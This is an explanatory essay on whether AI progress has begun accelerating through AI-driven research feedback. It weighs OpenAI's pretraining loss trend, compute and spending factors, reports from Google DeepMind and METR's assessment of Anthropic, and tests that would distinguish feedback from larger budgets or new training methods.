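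If the change came from reasoning models, people probably caused most of it, because they introduced the new training methods in 2024, when AI agents could do little research.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss, measured on code from its own software, for 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022.

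Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss in a paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as about five years did before. Even if a single model had produced all of that improvement, it would be only half of what AI Impacts counts as a moderate break.

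The earlier rate was unusually slow, which makes the later one look more dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that requires no feedback: OpenAI failed for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would look like an enormous speedup even if the research had advanced at a steady pace.

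The curve's shape could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text for the test. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

Loss also leaves out a large part of recent progress. After pretraining, developers teach models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve but explained that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the 22-point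 difference equals about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year.

In December, METR's researchers wrote that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while the Epoch index and METR's own index had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone explains the difference, the fall in loss shows that OpenAI's pretraining has improved very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

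### What money can buy

Progress can accelerate without help from AI if companies spend more. Genewein and colleagues get their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors and rounding down. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. The table shows how changing one factor would affect the total.

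| Change | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25-fold | 3.4 months |
| Spending grows fivefold instead of 2.5-fold | 22.5-fold | 2.7 months |
| Software efficiency grows sixfold instead of threefold | 22.5-fold | 2.7 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |

Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell a rush of investment from a sudden improvement in software research. The sixfold figure is a real estimate for recent models, so uncertainty about one factor is already as large as the change an observer would look for. Growth in effective compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. Genewein and colleagues think steady exponential growth in compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in what AI can do.

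*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a sceptical case centred on spending. It reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a popular test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concluded that the progress came from companies' spending rather than from AI itself.

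The test scores are poor evidence of slowing, because they can't exceed 100 percent and the leading models were nearing that limit. El Louadi also presented a graph with no sign of acceleration, but he had calculated its line from the growth of computing power and a scaling law, so it would have been smooth whatever the models did. His argument also predates the 2026 data. Still, he was right to ask how much of the progress came from larger budgets, which can't be determined from any one of the three public records alone.

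Money can also buy some of the improvement in software. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. A company can pay people to collect and filter data, so its software may become more efficient quickly even if the company gets no better at inventing algorithms. The experiment used far less computing power than commercial training runs, so the proportions may differ at that scale.

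### Reports from inside the companies

AI companies know how much they spend and how they use their own systems, but their reports so far give conflicting evidence about whether AI progress has departed from its earlier trend.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. By late November, however, Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor.

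Both statements could be true. If research had become hard enough to slow progress by a third, AI would have to make researchers 50 percent more productive just to restore the old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress that hadn't accelerated. The pace may also have changed between the two statements, although a few weeks is too short to measure that reliably. The October report is better evidence on whether progress has accelerated, because it compares measurements over time.

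A study of programmers helps explain why a large amount of AI-written code might barely change the pace of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. These gains would make sense if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release. Writing code 2.8 times as fast would then raise output by 30 percent, and writing it instantly would raise output by only about 56 percent, because programmers would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the result.

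The proportions may differ in AI research, where the other steps include waiting for training runs. But the study shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster a company is progressing.

The strongest evidence for feedback comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most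 informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

Other readers explained the published part of the data differently. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, and the industry's leading edge had not doubled its pace twice to become four times as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he asked in November 2026 why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't simply be the effect of reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

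This is a serious alternative, because nobody credits AI agents with the earlier acceleration at OpenAI. It means that readers can't determine the cause from the public graph, but it doesn't refute METR, whose staff saw internal records that nostalgebraist didn't.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump without a change of pace, but he says the unreleased models in METR's graph rule that out.

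### What feedback would look like

The clearest sign of feedback would be progress that keeps speeding up while a company's chips and staff stay the same. Larger budgets couldn't explain that, and a single new method could explain it only for a while.

| Cause of faster progress | What happens next if chips and staff stay the same |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in spending | The pace falls back |
| A new method such as reinforcement learning | The pace slows as the easy gains from the method run out |
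| Weak feedback | The pace slows, but less than it would without AI |
| Feedback strong enough for an explosion | The pace keeps rising |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses this test to judge what the findings at Anthropic imply. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, this work increases total research effort, and the added effort produces better AI. The first step looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in useful research work.

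The second step bears on whether thinking can replace computing power. Davidson notes that the supply of computing power hasn't started to grow faster, while AI has added a lot of labour. If a shortage of chips strictly limited research, the extra labour would have achieved little. A doubled pace therefore counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, provided that AI's labour caused the doubling. Chips could still become the limit later, when AI adds much more labour.

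The third step gains some support whatever caused the acceleration. If AI labour didn't cause it, then ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than people expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up many easy improvements. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow, and he wrote that it "could go either way".

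Keeping chips constant would complicate the measurement, because some methods help much more at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A company that never enlarged its small runs would gain only 10 percent. Past estimates of software progress could therefore be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies compare old and new methods every few months, because their training runs don't grow much in that time.

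A company is unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but it could train a model every few months with its latest methods and the same amount of computing power, and record how much better each one is. That would remove the effect of larger training runs. The company would also have to report how much computing power, staff time and purchased data its researchers had used, since these resources help them find better methods.

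Generation times would provide a separate check. If AI is speeding up the loop, they should get shorter, and each successor should need less human work. Spreading training over more chips could also shorten generations, so generation times are most useful alongside records of software efficiency. If software efficiency doubled after six months, then five, then four, with the same research budget and shorter generations each time, that would be hard to explain without feedback. One unusually good year could come from a new training method, without AI doing any of the research.
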